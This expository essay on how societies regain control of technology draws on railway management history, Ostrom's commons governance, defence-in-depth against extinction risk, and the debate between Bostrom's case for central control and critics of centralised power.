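Unlike the governments in Montreal, which limited a dangerous product, nineteenth-century railway managers wanted to keep their new technology and had to learn how to run it. Steam had made production and transport faster than people could manage with existing methods. Trains crashed, and companies lost track of freight cars for months. In *The Control Revolution*, Beniger (1986) called this a "crisis of control" and traced today's information technology to this period.

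The Western Railroad in Massachusetts ran trains in both directions on a single track without a telegraph, so the crew of a late train couldn't warn the one coming towards it. On 5 October 1841 two passenger trains met head-on, killing two people and injuring seventeen. The company then produced a report on how to avoid collisions and govern its employees, and its chief engineer, George Whistler, divided the line into sections with clear responsibilities. *The Industrial Revolution and the Crisis of Control* (2008), a blog summary of Beniger's account, lists synchronised watches, rules for collecting data, and three regional offices among the changes. The watches let crews follow one timetable, managers could use the data to see what was happening, and staff in the regional offices could act without waiting for headquarters.

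Larger railways, such as the New York and Erie, went further. Daniel McCallum split the Erie into geographical divisions in the 1850s and required daily reports, so that the head of operations would have a full record of each day. AcaWiki's *Control Through Communication* summarises his main ideas as clear duties for every position, and reports and checks that pass through the hierarchy. The Erie had also begun directing trains by telegraph in 1851, so a dispatcher could change the plan when a train was late.

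Beniger thought the same process later spread through the whole economy. Factories turned out more goods than local merchants could sell, so firms developed national advertising and mail-order selling. In 1890 the US census began counting people with punched cards. Extracts from the book in Whiki's *Beniger 1986* also describe "rationalization", which Beniger defined as destroying or ignoring information to make the rest easier to process. For example, a standard form records only a parcel's weight and destination, so one clerk can handle hundreds of parcels. But when a form has no space for a fact that matters, rationalization can produce rules like the one that killed the squirrels at Schiphol.

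*Imperial Origins of the Large Corporation* (2025) argues that the US Army already had the solution that this account seems to credit to managers responding to a new technology. By the 1820s the army had divisions, regular reports and strict accounts, because it had to move soldiers and supplies across a continent it was conquering. Army engineers then worked for the early railways, and one of them copied parts of the army's printed regulations into the rules of the Baltimore and Ohio. Whistler was also a former army engineer. In a review of Beniger's book, the statistician Cosma Shalizi also complains that it says little about the military and hardly looks beyond the United States.

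The army's methods had helped it take land from Indigenous nations, and on the railways they gave managers more power over workers. Beniger wrote that control returned in a more centralised form than before. People in small towns lost some control over their own affairs while railway superintendents gained control of the trains.

Better management inside each company did not settle matters between companies either. Schwantes's *Knowledge Generation, Managerial Reform, and Self-Regulation in the Nineteenth-Century American Railroad Industry* describes voluntary associations that tried to set common standards, published many reports, and mostly faded away. The railways did agree on standard time zones in 1883, which helped all of them at little cost. Adopting safer couplings between wagons was harder, because each company had to pay for its own while workers suffered most of the injuries. Congress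 made automatic couplers compulsory in 1893, more than fifty years after the Western's collision. Societies can regain control of a technology, but it may take decades, and they have to survive the accidents in the meantime.

### Ostrom and polycentric governance

Congress could settle the dispute over couplers because it had authority over every railway. The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom argued, against a common view, that shared resources do not always need such an authority or private owners. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she described Swiss pastures, Japanese forests and Spanish irrigation canals that their users had managed for centuries with their own rules.

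The successful cases had several features in common. It was clear who could use the resource. The rules suited local conditions, and users could change them. Monitors were users or answered to users. Penalties began small and rose for repeat offenders, and there were cheap ways to settle disputes. Higher authorities let the users organise. Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 studies in 2010 and found that the evidence supported these principles fairly well.

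One of Ostrom's own cases resembles the two towns sharing groundwater. By the 1940s hundreds of users, including cities and companies, were pumping too much water from the West Basin, under the coastal suburbs of Los Angeles, and seawater was seeping into the wells. Some of them sued in 1945, and the court asked state engineers to work out how much water the basin could supply. Users also formed an association, where they could study the findings and negotiate.

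They drafted an agreement to reduce pumping that would take effect only if the holders of about 80% of the water rights signed. Signing was safe because a user would have to cut back only if most others did too. The agreement began in 1955. The city of Hawthorne refused to sign and later lost in court. An official watermaster publishes how much each user pumps, so users can check on one another. A separate district charges for pumping and buys water to refill the basin, and the county injects fresh water along the coast to keep seawater out.

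This is polycentric governance, in which the users, the court, the watermaster, the district and the county each do part of the governing. The agreement still relied on force, because the court could punish anyone who broke it. The process was also slow. Users took about ten years to agree on the first cuts, and the court gave its final judgment in 1961.

In the 1970s Ostrom and her colleagues compared American police forces and found that small departments generally patrolled neighbourhoods at least as well as large ones, but crime laboratories and radio networks worked better when many departments shared them. This fits Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam's result that some problems need local variety and others need many people to act together.

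The approach is harder to apply globally. The pumpers of the West Basin lived near each other, could measure the water, and faced the same judge. Countries that emit carbon have no common judge, and a government that breaks its promise to cut emissions may suffer less from climate change than a low-lying island that kept its promise. In later work Ostrom argued that cities and regions needn't wait for a world agreement, because cutting pollution also brings them cleaner air and lower fuel bills. These local benefits are real, but they justify only part of the cuts needed to limit climate change. Factories can also move from a strict region to a lax one.

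Polycentric governance can also leave gaps that each centre assumes another has covered. In Texas in 2021, several organisations ran the gas and power systems, and none had made sure that power cuts would spare the gas supply. Someone needs to look for such gaps, even if they have no power to give orders.

### Three layers of defence

Some disasters are too large for people to learn from afterwards. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg consider how to stop a danger that could kill everyone. They describe three layers of defence:

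1. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting.
2. Response stops it from becoming global.
3. Resilience lets some people survive and recover even if it does.

With an engineered virus, for example, prevention means stopping terrorists from making it, response means finding and isolating early cases, and resilience means having isolated groups with stored food who could survive and rebuild. A layer can also rely on decisions made in advance, such as the rule that halted trading for five seconds during the Flash Crash.

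If c is the chance that a danger gets past prevention, g the chance that it then gets past response, and e the chance that it then gets past resilience, the chance of extinction is

p = c × g × e

Halving any one of the three probabilities also halves p, so money should go to whichever is cheapest to halve. For a large asteroid, g is close to 1 because nobody could contain the damage after impact. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would therefore spend on deflecting asteroids and securing food rather than on containment. In most other cases, the first improvements to a layer are the cheapest, so a large enough budget should cover all three layers.

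They warn that some conditions weaken several layers at once. A regional war might never threaten humanity itself, but it could stop countries from cooperating against something that does. Their calculation leaves out interactions between the layers, and an invented example shows how much these can matter. Suppose coordination has broken down 10% of the time, and each layer fails 50% of the time during those breakdowns but only 10% of the time when institutions are working together.

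| | Working together | Coordination breakdown | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the time | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Any one layer fails | 10% | 50% | 14% |
| All three layers fail | 0.1% | 12.5% | 1.34% |

An analyst who studied each layer separately would find that it fails 14% of the time. Multiplying the three figures gives a 0.27% risk (0.14³) that all three layers fail, but the true risk is 1.34%, about five times as high. Multiplying still works if the analyst uses the right conditional probabilities. Once prevention has failed, a breakdown becomes a more likely explanation, so the chance that response also fails is 24%. If both have failed, the chance that resilience fails too is 39%.

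The example also matters for deciding where to spend money. Making breakdowns half as common would cut the risk from 1.34% to 0.72%. Halving one layer's failures only when institutions are working together would cut it to about 1.30%, because nearly all the danger comes from breakdowns. An emergency service that trains only for days when the telephones work may therefore be improving the wrong thing. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues similarly advise against keeping the plan for a power cut on a computer.

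A seemingly unrelated event can damage one layer. In 1977 a bomb closed an airport in the Canary Islands, and planes diverted to nearby Tenerife. They crowded the taxiway, so departing aircraft had to taxi along the runway. Two jumbo jets collided there in fog, killing 583 people.

### The case for a single centre

A society threatened by coordination failures might want one authority that can impose coordination. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the global version a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent threats to its own supremacy and control the main features of the world. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a powerful AI system. Any of these could end arms races, because it would have no rivals.

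Bostrom gave a stronger reason for central control in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (useful) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys any civilisation that discovers it, and nobody knows how to uninvent a technology. He hypothesised that the urn contains at least one black ball and that continued invention will eventually draw it, unless the world first becomes much better at governing itself.

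He asked readers to imagine that anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home from ordinary materials. If one person in ten million would use such a bomb, a world of eight billion people would have 800 attackers. If the police stopped 99% of them, eight would still succeed. Deterrence doesn't work on people who are willing to die, and a treaty between governments can't bind private individuals.

Bostrom thought a world in this position would need preventive policing good enough to stop nearly everyone, and global governance that could make every state take part. His most extreme version is a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everyone would have to wear. He acknowledged that such powers could serve a tyrant. He didn't claim that the hypothesis was true, only that if a black ball exists, weaker measures may not be enough. Nobody has been able to show that one exists or to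 rule it out.

### What a single centre could get wrong

The economist Bryan Caplan described the opposite danger in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). He asked why totalitarian governments, which try to control nearly every part of life, hadn't lasted longer. One reason was that leaders died and their successors sometimes reformed the system, as Deng Xiaoping did after Mao. Another was that people could compare their lives with life in freer, richer countries.

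Technology could weaken both checks. Better surveillance would make it easier to find disloyal officials before they rose to power, and medicine might keep a dictator alive for much longer. A world government would leave no other countries. Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last at least another thousand, but only a 0.1% chance if the number of independent countries didn't fall. These are one economist's guesses, but his reasoning is sound. No other country could defeat a bad world government, take in its citizens or give them an example to copy.

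A single central authority can do enormous harm without intending to. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials reported huge harvests that didn't exist. The government took grain based on these reports, and tens of millions of people starved. Twenty years later, officials in a few poor districts let families farm their own plots. Harvests improved, and within about six years nearly the whole country had adopted the practice. Grain output rose by about a third in that time, though higher prices and more fertiliser also helped. Experiments like this need someone who is free to try what the central authority hasn't approved.

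Letting regions decide independently can be an advantage or a danger, depending on the problem. Suppose each decision has a 20% chance of being badly wrong, and either one centre decides for ten regions or each region decides for itself.

| | One centre decides | Ten regions decide independently |
|---|---|---|
| Every region gets it wrong | 20% | About 1 in 10 million |
| At least one region gets it wrong | 20% | 89% |

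For farming policy, the first row matters more, because the regions that get it right can feed the others and show them what works. The second row matters more when one region's mistake can kill people everywhere, as when a laboratory releases a deadly virus. Bostrom's argument is about the second kind of problem and doesn't justify central control of the first kind. Even for the second kind, countries can follow a common rule without one government controlling everything. The ozone protocol, for example, bound nearly every country to rules on a short list of chemicals but didn't regulate their other affairs.

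*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) uses the term "response risk" for the chance that measures against a feared catastrophe cause harm themselves. Governments have what the paper calls a "Stomp Reflex", a habit of using emergencies to strengthen their authority. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and it became part of the basis for mass surveillance that the public learned about only in 2013. The threat of nuclear war also helped give the American president sole power to order a nuclear attack.

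A study of natural disasters found that governments that used more emergency powers had more deaths, even after allowing for the size of the disaster. That doesn't prove the powers caused the deaths, since governments with weak emergency services may rely on such powers more. But the finding doesn't support the idea that stronger powers save lives.

Cremer and Kemp object that Bostrom dismisses simpler options, such as giving up a dangerous line of research. For example, governments agreed in 1976 to ban hostile uses of weather modification, and seem to have mostly stopped work on it. The comparison is only partly fair, because weather modification was never a very good weapon. Cremer and Kemp also say that the organisations most able to build catastrophic technologies are often armies, powerful states and large companies, which would probably run the surveillance or escape it.

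Cremer and Kemp's own remedy is more democracy. They want ordinary citizens to debate and approve policies on catastrophic risk, partly because the public would bear the consequences and partly because a group of people who think differently can find better answers than a group of similar experts. The second claim relies on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, which the mathematician Abigail Thompson has criticised as much less applicable to real groups than its users suppose. The historical evidence is stronger. Cremer and Kemp note that democracies have rarely had famines, although many have failed to end malnutrition. A free press and the fear of losing an election make it hard for governments to ignore starving people.

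Democratic debate also takes time, and citizens can't discuss a secret threat in public. AI-assisted deliberation might speed up the debate, but governments will still have to make some decisions before it and have them reviewed later. Cremer and Kemp don't explain how a democracy would stop the eight remaining bombers in Bostrom's example. But until there is good evidence of a black ball, the powers needed to stop the bombers look more dangerous than the threat, because governments have abused such powers many times and nobody has yet found a black-ball technology.

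### Measures that help under either view

People who disagree about central control can still agree on some precautions. Slack, such as stored food, spare transformers or staff with spare time, gives a central authority time to act and helps local people cope if it doesn't. Systems that can be disconnected from each other stop a failure from spreading, whoever is in charge. Reversible decisions let people correct the mistakes of both governments and markets.

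| Measure | Example | Main cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | A month's grain in store | Money tied up in things that mostly sit idle | Disasters that outlast the reserve |
| Separable systems | A town that can run its own power for a week | Duplicate equipment and less specialisation | Dangers that cross borders by themselves, such as an airborne virus |
| Reversible decisions | A law that expires unless legislators renew it | Delay, and less reason to invest | Harm that nobody can undo |

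Owners tend to buy too little slack because others share the benefit. Suppose a backup generator costs a hospital $50,000 a year and would prevent $10 million of harm in a power cut that has a 1% chance of happening each year. The generator prevents an average of $100,000 of harm a year, so it is worth buying. But if patients and their families would bear $7 million of the harm, the hospital itself saves only $30,000 a year on average and may decide against it. A legal requirement or a subsidy can correct this. The power plants that skipped winter protection in Texas had a similar incentive.

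A nearly decomposable structure, like Hora's watches, takes a little more work when nothing is going wrong, and a unit that cuts itself off completely also cannot get help from the others. Connections that operators can open and close keep that help available, but they take more work than a permanent link or no link, because operators have to test them regularly and each side must be able to manage alone for a while.

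Making a policy easy to reverse can lead people to doubt that it will last. Chemical companies invested in substitutes for CFCs because they expected the limits to stay, and they might have waited if governments had seemed likely to change their minds. The members of the Montreal Protocol kept the goal fixed but could revise the dates and the list of chemicals. Emergency powers, by contrast, are safer with an end date that the government can't extend on its own. Even then, the end date is a weak protection if legislators renew the powers without much thought. Congress set many of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, then made most of them permanent in March 2006.
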